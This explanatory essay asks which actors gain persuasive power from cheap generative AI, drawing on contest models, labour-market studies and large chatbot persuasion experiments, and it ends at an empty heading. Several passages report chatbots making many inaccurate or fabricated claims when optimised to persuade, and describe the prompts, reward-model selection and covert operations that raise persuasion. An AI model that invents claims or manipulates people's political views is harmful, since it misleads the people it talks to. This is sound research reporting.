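# Who gains persuasive power from cheap generative AI

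## The actors and what cheap generation changes for them

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. They have made it cheap to write a press release, a campaign advert or a letter to a legislator, and nearly as cheap to write a hundred versions in several languages. Companies, political campaigns, social media personalities, newspapers, private citizens and intelligence services all use them, and all sometimes try to change what other people think or do. Much of the research is about how persuasive the models are, which doesn't settle who gains influence from them. Persuaders compete with one another, so a tool that helps all of them may not give any of them an advantage.

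### Absolute and relative gain

Researchers usually express a message's persuasive effect as the average change in attitude or behaviour it causes, in percentage points, compared with a control group of similar people who did not receive it. This is an effect per person, so the total also depends on reach, which is how many people receive the message and how often. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach varies more than the effect per person: popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as the average one.

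Economists can measure how persuasive a message is separately from how many people it reaches. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper on political rhetoric, uses a "persuasion rate" from earlier work by DellaVigna and Gentzkow. In its simplest form, this is the difference in outcome between treated and untreated groups, divided by the difference in exposure and then by the share of people who would not have acted anyway. Suppose 12 per cent of people donate in towns where a charity advertised and 10 per cent donate elsewhere, and that 40 per cent of people in the advertised towns saw the advert and nobody elsewhere did. The raw difference is 2 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives 5 per cent, and dividing that by 0.9, the share who would not have donated anyway, gives about 5.6 per cent. The advert therefore persuaded about 5.6 per cent of the viewers who would not otherwise have donated. A bigger advertising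 budget would raise the 2 points but not the 5.6 per cent.

Relative influence is an actor's share of all the opinion change or action that a contest produces. If one campaign on a ballot measure wins over 60,000 people and another wins over 40,000, the smaller campaign's share is 40 per cent. If a new tool doubles both totals, the smaller campaign gains 40,000 people but its share stays the same. If the tool doubles only the smaller campaign's total, because the larger one already had all the writers it could use, the smaller campaign's share rises to 57 per cent, and the larger one's share falls even though it has lost no supporters. Shares don't show the size of the lead, which is what counts in a vote. When both totals double, the larger campaign's lead also doubles, from 20,000 people to 40,000.

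### Which stages became cheaper

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps: a person receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to AI and argues that nearly all earlier research skipped the first step. Comparing actors is easier if the process is divided further, into making a message, getting it to people, holding their attention, being believed and having the effect last.

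The costs that have collapsed are those of producing messages, which includes translating them, microtargeting them (fitting each message to the known traits of its recipient) and replying to people. Replying may be the largest change, since a written answer to each person's objections used to require a human. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) works out when a model is cheaper than a human writer, using propaganda posts as its case. If a writer earns *w* an hour and writes *H* posts an hour, each post costs *w/H*. If a model produces a post for *c*, a human reviewer at the same wage checks *R* posts an hour, and a share *p* of the posts is usable, each usable post costs (*c + w/R*)/*p*. Since *c* is close to nothing once the model exists, the model is cheaper whenever *R/H* is greater than 1/*p*. With one usable post in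 five, a reviewer only has to read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Models were much weaker when the paper came out, and *p* is now far higher for routine writing.

Generative AI has not made it cheap to reach an audience. Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and paid about 200 dollars for 55 conversations. Each conversation cost around five cents for the model and more than three and a half dollars for advertising, so a free model would have cut the bill by little more than 1 per cent. Simon and Altay similarly argue in *Generative AI and elections* that AI lowers the price of composing personalised political messages, but platforms still charge to deliver them.

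*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) describes distribution opportunities as having expanded along with production, and notes that much synthetic content is optimised to grab attention, rank high in search or exploit algorithmic trends. On a platform that recommends posts from strangers, each post has some chance of reaching a large audience, and a model lets a person with no followers make many more posts. But everyone else can do the same, and the time people spend looking at screens does not grow to match. Cheap production therefore gives some extra reach to those who start early or post where few others do, though it is unclear how much of that reach lasts once others copy them.

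Attention is scarce for the same reason. Being believed is harder to classify, because it depends on both the strength of an argument and trust in whoever makes it. Experiments have found models very good at supplying arguments in text conversation. One measure researchers use is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. On trust, Simon and Altay observe that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more effect than a high-quality one from an average user, because people rely on the BBC to have checked it, and better picture quality does not create that reliance. Disclosure, or telling the audience that AI made or helped to make a message, could weaken trust further or make no difference. For lasting effects, a persuader who can come back to the same person next month has an obvious advantage over one who can't, and that access again depends on reach.

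A message has no effect until it has passed every stage, so extra output is worth little to an actor that cannot distribute it. An actor should therefore gain most when the stage that became cheaper was the one holding it back. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour, and to have its largest political effects where it relaxes limits on production and monitoring for actors with little capacity of their own.

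Cheap generation may not favour weaker actors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that power could flow to whoever can best obtain and deploy the most capable systems, which may well mean large corporations, campaigns and states. It also allows for the opposite, that cheap and widely available persuasion helps small charities and grassroots activists against richer rivals. Which of these happens depends partly on what rich actors lacked before. They had plenty of written copy but never enough people to hold a long individual conversation with every voter or customer. If models now supply those conversations, an actor who already owns the contact list gains as well.

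### The actors

Public relations firms sell influence to companies, trade groups and governments, which want good coverage and favourable rules. The firms already have professional writers and contacts among journalists and officials. Writing cost them money, but the harder part was usually getting a reporter to run the story. Cheap generation will therefore probably cut their costs more than it extends their influence. It could even hurt the firms while helping their clients, who can now draft press releases themselves. Astroturfing, which is organised advocacy disguised as spontaneous messages from ordinary citizens, is an exception because it needs many distinct voices, and generative AI can produce them. Campaigns used to have to hire many writers or send suspiciously similar letters.

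Political campaigns want votes and money by a fixed date. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes campaigners as using AI to assist or replace the expensive people who personalise emails, text donors and choose audiences. Before generative AI, campaigns of different sizes faced different limits. Persily (2024), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, gives the example of a challenger who could not afford adverts, professional materials, a jingle or a team of volunteers to talk with voters. A model can provide all of these, but not the airtime or the voter data. Simon and Altay point out that major parties can assemble voter data from several sources, while smaller parties often cannot pay for it.

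Influencers, meaning individuals with a large personal following on social media, want to keep that following and earn from it. They already have reach and a good deal of trust, but their output was usually limited by the hours one person can spend filming, editing and answering comments. Models ease that limit. However, people follow influencers because they feel they know them, so an influencer who hands over too much of the work may lose the personal connection that made the extra output worth having. Simon and Altay note that news influencers who use AI to mislead also risk being exposed by competitors.

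Ordinary citizens want officials, companies and neighbours to listen to them. They have numbers and the credibility of being real constituents or customers. Most have little or no audience, so generative AI probably helps them mainly in formal channels that have to accept whatever arrives, such as a legislator's inbox, a regulator's public consultation or a complaints office. Citizens could already write to these, but they were held back by a lack of time, confidence, or skill in the official language. Chatbots such as Resistbot, which helps Americans draft and send messages to their elected leaders, address those obstacles directly. However, the staff who read the messages have no more time than before, and a flood of fluent letters may lead them to give each one less weight.

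Publishers, here mainly news organisations, want readers, revenue and a reputation for accuracy. They have reporters and a known name, so they have more reputation to lose than a fabricator does. Writing was a small part of the cost of journalism compared with finding things out and checking them, and a model that writes faster does not contact sources. Simon and Altay argue that cheaper production helps newsrooms less than it helps bad-faith actors, because newsrooms already have better financial and institutional support and audiences may punish them for relying on AI.

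Covert operators are state agencies, and contractors working for them or for parties, that try to shift opinion while hiding who is speaking. They had money and fake accounts but were short of people who could write convincingly as locals. Goldstein and colleagues describe how networks of automated accounts gave themselves away by posting identical text, and how an editor began to investigate a front website of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, after its invented journalists plagiarised one another. Models remove much of this difficulty and ease the shortage of foreign-language staff that Persily mentions. Because a lack of writers held them back, covert operators should be among the largest gainers, at least in producing content, though they still start with no real audience. Goldstein and colleagues add that some of the firms hired for this work look like ordinary marketing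 or public relations agencies, which makes it hard for AI companies to refuse them as customers.

Suppliers are the companies that build AI models and run the chatbots and answer services based on them. They want users and revenue, and most would deny wanting to persuade anyone about politics. Unlike the other actors, they already have a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots at hundreds of millions a week, and some of that talk is about politics. Before chatbots, a technology company could rank and recommend other people's words but could not answer each user in its own words. Suppliers also control post-training, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, which can make a model more persuasive or more reluctant to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding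 which positions a model will argue for, even when both sides have equal access. Nyhan and colleagues see a risk that, where a state controls AI development, the regime's preferred account of events ends up in the model.

### What the evidence can show

No single method follows a message through all of its stages or compares all seven kinds of actor. Formal theory comes closest to showing how persuasive power is divided among them, because a model can include every actor and let each respond to the others. For example, *Polarization by Design* (2025) works out what distribution of opinion a political elite would choose as persuasion gets cheaper. The results of such models depend on goals and costs that are assumed rather than measured.

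In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them messages or conversations, and then question them. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again, while a control group chatted about something non-political. Random assignment makes this the clearest way to find out whether a message changes minds. But it doesn't test the hard part, which is getting people's attention, because participants have agreed to take part and are paid for their attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14 per cent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. With that much disagreement, a survey result is a poor guide to the size of an effect in a real campaign. Some studies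 don't measure attitude change and instead ask people how persuasive they find a message, but Chen and colleagues report that these ratings are rarely correlated with how persuasive the message is.

Field experiments keep random assignment but take place during people's ordinary use of media, products or services. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had an assistant argue an assigned side on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, when conversations allowed it. Participants did not have to raise the subject, so the experiment covers whether people encounter the arguments as well as whether they accept them. Effects in field experiments are small relative to everyday variation, so detecting them requires large samples. Each experiment also covers only one service at one time. A trial of one advertiser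 cannot show whether an advantage gained while few rivals have the tool would last once they all do.

Measurements of use show who has adopted generative AI and how fast, but not whether it has made them more persuasive. Researchers can survey people about what they use, or use software to estimate the AI-written share of a body of text, which is the fraction that a language model wrote or substantially altered. A company that writes a quarter of its press releases with a model may have saved money on salaries without persuading anyone new. The detection software also makes mistakes, particularly on text that a person has edited.

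Elections have real stakes and real opponents but no control group, so a challenger who used AI and won might have won without it. Candidates who adopt AI early also differ from the rest in ambition, money and desperation. Case reports of covert operations and fake letter campaigns cover only those that somebody caught, so clumsy operators are probably over-represented. These reports can establish that a tactic exists and sometimes how it worked, but a count of accounts or posts does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

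Audience figures for publishers and influencers are valuable because they measure reach directly, and much of the argument depends on reach. But they are poor evidence of why reach changes. A newspaper can lose visitors because an AI service answered their questions, a social network changed its ranking, or readers were tired of the news, and the traffic log looks much the same in each case.

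## What theory predicts when persuasion becomes cheaper

Economists often study lobbying, litigation and political advertising as contests, in which rivals spend money to improve their own chances at each other's expense. In the simplest model, each side's share of influence equals its share of total spending on reaching people. Real persuasion is more complicated, but even in this model, the same fall in costs can help a small actor or leave it little better off.

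### Shares in a contest

Suppose a company with a budget of 100 and a residents' group with a budget of 10 are on opposite sides of a planning dispute. Each has to spend 8 on producing a campaign (copy, design, a video) and spends the rest on reaching people. The company therefore spends 92 on reach and the group spends 2, which is 2.1 per cent of the total. Generative AI then cuts the production cost to 0.5 for both. The group now spends 9.5 on reach and the company 99.5, so the group's share rises to 8.7 per cent. If the company also buys a model that doubles the effect of each contact, its 99.5 counts as 199 and the group's share falls to about 4.6 per cent.

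| | Company's effective reach | Group's effective reach | Group's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs 8 each | 92 | 2 | 2.1% | 90 |
| Production costs 0.5 each | 99.5 | 9.5 | 8.7% | 90 |
| Company's effect per contact also doubles | 199 | 9.5 | 4.6% | 189.5 |
| Both sides' effect doubles | 199 | 19 | 8.7% | 180 |

The group's initial gain depends on production being a fixed cost, the same for both sides. Before the price cut, production took 80 per cent of the group's budget and only 8 per cent of the company's. If it instead took the same percentage of every budget, the group would have 9.1 per cent of the influence before and after the cut. The group can't exceed that share, because even with free production its share of influence only equals its share of the money, 10 out of 110. Once production costs 0.5, making it cheaper still adds less than half a percentage point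 to the group's share.

The company recovers only if it has a model that the group lacks. A twofold advantage is plausible, at least in conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinion about 2.7 times as much as ordinary people did and about 1.6 times as much as elite debaters. The advantage may be different for adverts and press releases.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive this kind of formula from how an audience might weigh evidence. The audience starts with a belief about which side is right, sees the evidence each side has paid to produce, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The odds that it sides with A equal its prior odds, multiplied by a factor for any bias towards A's evidence and by a power of the ratio of A's evidence to B's. If the audience has no prior leaning or bias, the power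 is 1, and evidence is proportional to spending, then A's chance of persuading the audience equals its share of the spending.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 2 turns small advantages in evidence into large ones and leaves the residents' group with only 0.9 per cent after production gets cheaper. With an exponent of one half, which means strongly diminishing returns to spending, the group has about 24 per cent.

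*Contested Persuasion*, by Skaperdas and Vaidya, also accounts for truth by letting the side that is right produce more evidence for the same money. The size of this advantage depends partly on how well the media filter out false claims. If the group is right and its spending is therefore four times as productive, cheaper production raises its share from 8 per cent to about 28 per cent. If the company is right and has the same advantage, the group's share rises from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. The model also includes each side's organisation, meaning its databases, expertise and access to the decision-maker, and cheap text does little to provide that access.

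Under a different formula, the group may gain nothing. In one version of Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, spending raises only the chance of finding a convincing piece of evidence, and the probability of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. If returns to spending are constant, cheaper production does not help the group, because the gap is 90 before and after. The group gains only if its extra 7.5 achieves more than the company's, as it would with diminishing returns. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) also found that in one contest of this type, a side's best level of spending does not depend on what its rival spends, so it would not spend more in response to a newly effective opponent.

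Both formulas describe a single listener, which limits what they imply for elections. If each of 10,000 voters independently had an 8.7 per cent chance of siding with the residents' group, the group would lose practically every time. Quadrupling its share would help in a fundraising drive, where every convert brings in money, but would make almost no difference to its chance of winning a referendum.

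### When effort stops being a signal

In these contest models, the audience takes evidence at face value, but real audiences often consider how much effort it took to produce. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can convey information that words alone cannot. Suppose a well-suited job applicant can write a tailored letter in an hour, while a poorly suited one would need four hours to work out what the job involves. If the chance of an interview is worth two hours' work, only the first applicant writes, and the employer can infer ability from the letter's existence. If generative AI can write the letter in a minute, writing is worthwhile for both, and the employer can no longer make that inference, even though the letters have improved. Similarly, a constituent's letter to a legislator used to show that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it.

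In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the argument on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, which they split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, and gave double weight to the five about engagement with the particular job. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

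In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the last four months of the data, this had fallen to about $15. Higher-scoring proposals used to take longer to write, and they predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the ones that took longer scored lower. Across all hired workers, the score no longer predicted a good result, even though scores varied more than before.

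To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals conveyed no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages would fall by 5 per cent. Able workers lose partly because they tend to charge more and, without an informative proposal, can't show that they are worth it. This is an extreme case, because employers in 2024 still valued good proposals somewhat.

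Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site relied on instead. Only some membership plans included the AI tool, so they could compare freelancers with and without access before and after its launch. Access made letters more tailored, especially for freelancers who had tailored theirs least, and raised the chance of a callback by 5.2 per cent, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote every letter themselves lost much of the reward for doing so.

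Employers gave more weight to reputation scores based on past work, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in total hiring or wages in the five months after the launch.

If editors, officials and customers react as these employers did, generative AI will shift influence towards people whose standing the audience can check by something other than their writing, such as a well-known firm or a reporter with a record. But officials might take longer to adjust than employers, because an employer soon finds out whether a freelancer was any good, whereas a legislator may never learn whether the person behind a letter cared about the issue.

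### Polarised opinion as insurance

Contest models start from an existing dispute, whereas *Polarization by Design* models a governing elite that shapes opinion in advance because it will need public support for policies it has not yet chosen. In each period, the elite learns which of two policies it wants, and its preference in the next period is random. It can pay to move public opinion, and it can enact its preferred policy if at least half the public supports it. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

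Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite and moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². If 70 per cent of people support the first policy and the elite comes to want the second, it has to move 20 per cent of the public, which costs 1 and cancels out the benefit. From 55 per cent, the same change of policy costs about 0.06. At exactly 50 per cent, the elite can enact either policy at no cost. An elite that doesn't know what it will want next therefore does best with an evenly divided public, and the paper proves that a single elite that moves opinion always moves it towards an even split. Cheaper persuasion makes the shifts in opinion larger. If the cost drops to 5*x*², a 20-point move costs 0.2, and the elite will make shifts that it would previously have skipped.

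This result depends on the elite being uncertain about which policy it will want in the future. An elite that expects to want the same policy for decades has little use for a divided public when that policy already has majority support. Polarisation here means only closeness to a 50–50 split, so a public whose two halves disagree mildly and get along well still counts as polarised. The same reasoning applies to a well-meaning government that has to persuade the public each time circumstances change.

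The second half of the paper adds a rival elite that always wants the opposite policy, holds power in alternate periods and has the same persuasion technology. An even split then becomes risky for the incumbent, because the rival can exploit it just as easily. The incumbent may prefer to push opinion to a point where reversing it would cost the rival more than it would gain, which the paper calls a "semi-lock". If shifting opinion by *x* costs 25*x*², the semi-lock is at 70 per cent support.

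As persuasion gets cheaper, the incumbent needs more agreement to create a lock. At 5*x*², the rival would pay for a shift of nearly 45 points, so the incumbent needs about 95 per cent support. Below 4*x*², the rival would pay to overturn even unanimous support. Moderately cheaper persuasion could therefore lead an incumbent to build more consensus, but very cheap persuasion makes a lock impossible. In the paper's long-run simulations, opinion converges on an even split when costs are low, because neither elite can stop the other from shifting it back.

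In that case, neither elite gains power relative to the other. Each gets its way while in office, and the public loses the restraint that settled opinion used to place on both. But in the model, only the elite in power can persuade anyone. There are no newspapers or citizens' groups, and the opposition can't respond until it takes office. If it could, the two elites would compete to persuade the public in each period, as the company and the residents' group do, and holding office would be less of an advantage.

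### Four predictions about who gains

People who expect the rich to gain usually point, as Hackenburg and colleagues do, to unequal access to the most capable AI systems. In the planning dispute, this is the case where only the company's effect per contact doubles. The advantage lasts only if the best system stays well ahead of what others can afford. A rich actor might maintain that lead through post-training, or by testing hundreds of messages on an audience that small actors don't have. If ordinary subscriptions catch up within a year, the advantage ends within that year.

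Early forecasts focused more on the total amount of AI persuasion than on how it would be distributed among actors. In 2021 some writers on AI risk, including the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in his essay "What 2026 Looks Like", expected AI-generated propaganda to spread quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of that essay's predictions came true, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

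The argument that newcomers gain depends on fixed costs. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, partly as a tool and partly because using it gets them into the news. The news coverage should fade as AI stops being a novelty, but the savings could last, and they don't have to be large to matter. Schneier on Security mentions Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group that claims to have cut the time it spends drafting fundraising appeals by a third. If total production costs in the planning dispute fell by a third, from 8 to about 5.3, the residents' group would more than double its share, from 2.1 to 4.7 per cent.

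Lower fixed costs also let in actors that could not afford to take part before. Suppose ten more groups join the dispute, each with a budget of 5 and its own opinion. None of them could have paid a production cost of 8, but when production costs 0.5, each has 4.5 left to spend on reach. Together they take 29 per cent of the influence, and the company's share falls to 65 per cent. The original residents' group has 6.2 per cent, down from the 8.7 it would have had without them. Newcomers can therefore gain substantial influence as a class even if each has very little.

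Another possibility is that the money and influence go to suppliers. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models companies that sell writing help to people trying to prove their ability. A supplier can profit by improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then need more impressive work to stand out and buy more help to produce it. The stronger applicants may end up spending more without becoming easier to identify. When two or more suppliers offer the same existing tool, competition lowers the price of using it to the cost of computing, and operating profit disappears. But if suppliers have to pay for development first, the market may support only one, which can charge a monopoly price.

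Platforms that sell reach could profit too. In the planning dispute, the two sides together save 15 on production and spend all of it on reach. If the amount of attention for sale is fixed, its price rises by about 16 per cent and the advertising platform collects the whole 15. But this kind of income doesn't necessarily come with influence over opinion. A company that sells the same tool to both sides can get rich without affecting the outcome, unless it also influences which positions the tool can be used to support.

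Finally, perhaps nobody gains much, because people have no more time to read and watch than before. The Freelancer.com data fit this fairly well. Galdin and Silbert report that applications per job rose from about 29 to 63 after ChatGPT, while the number employers seem to have considered, judging by clicks and rankings, rose only from about 12 to 17. Employers filled jobs at almost the same rate as before, so each application's average chance of success fell by more than half.

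Cheaper production can change each side's share of attention even when total attention is limited. If the company and the residents' group compete for a fixed 94 units of attention, cheaper production raises the group's part from 2 units to about 8 and cuts the company's from 92 to about 86. Shares stay the same only if something other than the volume of messages determines who gets noticed. On Freelancer.com, the proportion of applications from people who had never won a job there rose from 13 to 21 per cent after ChatGPT's release. But the site ranks applicants mainly by reputation and past performance, so many of these applications were probably too far down the list for employers to read.

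## Survey experiments on how well AI persuades

In the planning dispute, the company regained its lead only because it, unlike the residents' group, had a model that doubled the effect of each contact. Survey experiments can show whether models are that persuasive and, to some extent, whether a small group could get one that is. Since 2024, researchers have recruited more than 100,000 people for experiments in which chatbots try to change their minds, usually about politics.

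### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again.

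A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more than a 200-word argument it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Newspapers and writers of press releases mainly publish, so they don't get this extra effect unless they also run a chatbot.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. The difference came from OpenAI's own post-training, which outsiders can't inspect. A supplier can therefore make all its customers' chatbots more or less persuasive with a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

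The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no detectable difference. Adding a separate scoring model, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone, did make models more persuasive. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average for open models, which anyone can download. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At best, post-training made a model 51 per cent more persuasive. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points from the scoring model.

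Choosing a good prompt costs much less. The team tested eight sets of instructions. The best, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That 27 per cent gain is available to anyone who can write a prompt. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views.

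### AI against skilled people

In their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar scale and did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. They offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
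| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Even the most persuasive human debater had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

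The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and message length. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The lead may therefore depend on the medium. A campaign that texts voters, who would find a 300-word reply odd, might get a persuader only about as good as a coached champion debater.

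AI would still be much cheaper. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, whereas Chen and colleagues paid about five cents for the model's side of a shorter conversation. An organisation that could never afford canvassers gains more from that price difference than from the extra points of persuasion.

The contest probably overstates AI's advantage over human persuaders, for two reasons. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to type every message from scratch, whereas campaign staff can paste in prepared answers. Everyone was also talking to a stranger, while influencers, local activists and neighbours persuade people who already know them. The contest did not test whether AI can persuade people better than someone they know.

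### Claim density and accuracy

The slowed-down AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once they allowed for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was human. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed down, its scores fell by about 12 points each for the strength of its arguments and for how much participants had learned, but only about half as much for enjoyment and feeling understood.

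The 2025 experiments showed a similar pattern across prompts, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in persuasion. But a prompt that adds facts also changes tone and length, which makes it harder to be sure that the claims were the cause. If they were, each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

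None of these reasons requires the claims to be true, as long as the listener can't tell. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This isn't very surprising, since someone who spends fifteen minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger has little to help them tell an invented statistic from a real one.

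Falsehood doesn't seem to help by itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But pushing a model to produce more facts also tends to make its claims less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had started out opposed. In those conversations 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that models run out of true claims and start inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

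This trade-off could favour covert operators over publishers and established charities, because an anonymous account loses little when caught in an error. But invented claims persuade no better than real ones, so an honest actor loses persuasive power only if checking its claims leaves it with fewer to make. Honest actors are therefore at the greatest disadvantage on subjects where good evidence is scarce. Their disadvantage also depends on the model, since some models in the 2026 contest were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

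Some evidence suggests that a higher density of claims does not always make AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the fact-heavy prompt used in the earlier experiments. The study measured how much each chatbot increased the share of people who took its side. With the prompt, that increase went from 17 to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but from 20 to 11 for GPT-5.

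They also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relationship with attitude change, and citing sources and numbers had none. The result for suggesting action is hard to interpret, since a chatbot may do this mainly with people it has already persuaded. Rating how a chatbot cites evidence is different from counting its checkable claims, so the two sets of findings may be compatible. A prompt that works for a campaign on one model can backfire on another. Checking this requires a test with hundreds or thousands of participants, which a national party can afford more easily than a residents' group.

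### Microtargeting

Before these experiments, many people expected AI to persuade by tailoring arguments to personal data, which would favour whoever held the most data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested that idea on about 3,700 Americans in May 2024. GPT-4 challenged each person's view on immigration or on the role of teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, occupation, party and other details. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and asked the other questions designed to make people reconsider their own views.

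Most versions shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. With a far larger sample, Hackenburg and colleagues did find a benefit from tailoring, but it averaged only 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation, and did not exceed 1 point with any of their three methods.

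Argyle and colleagues also found that conversations were not clearly more persuasive than single messages, whereas the larger experiments found them 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive. These results may not conflict, because the effects in the Argyle study were so small that a similar percentage gain would be only about 1 to 2 points, which the study could have missed. It also used an older model and short exchanges.

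Some studies are more favourable to tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated political messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give slightly more to politicians who used them, about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of ideology. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one study, and messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a campaign with out-of-date records could raise less by personalising.

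Small groups can therefore get most of the available effect with one good generic message. Large parties and companies still benefit from using their data to decide whom to contact, which can matter a great deal when they want people to act.

### Votes, signatures and donations

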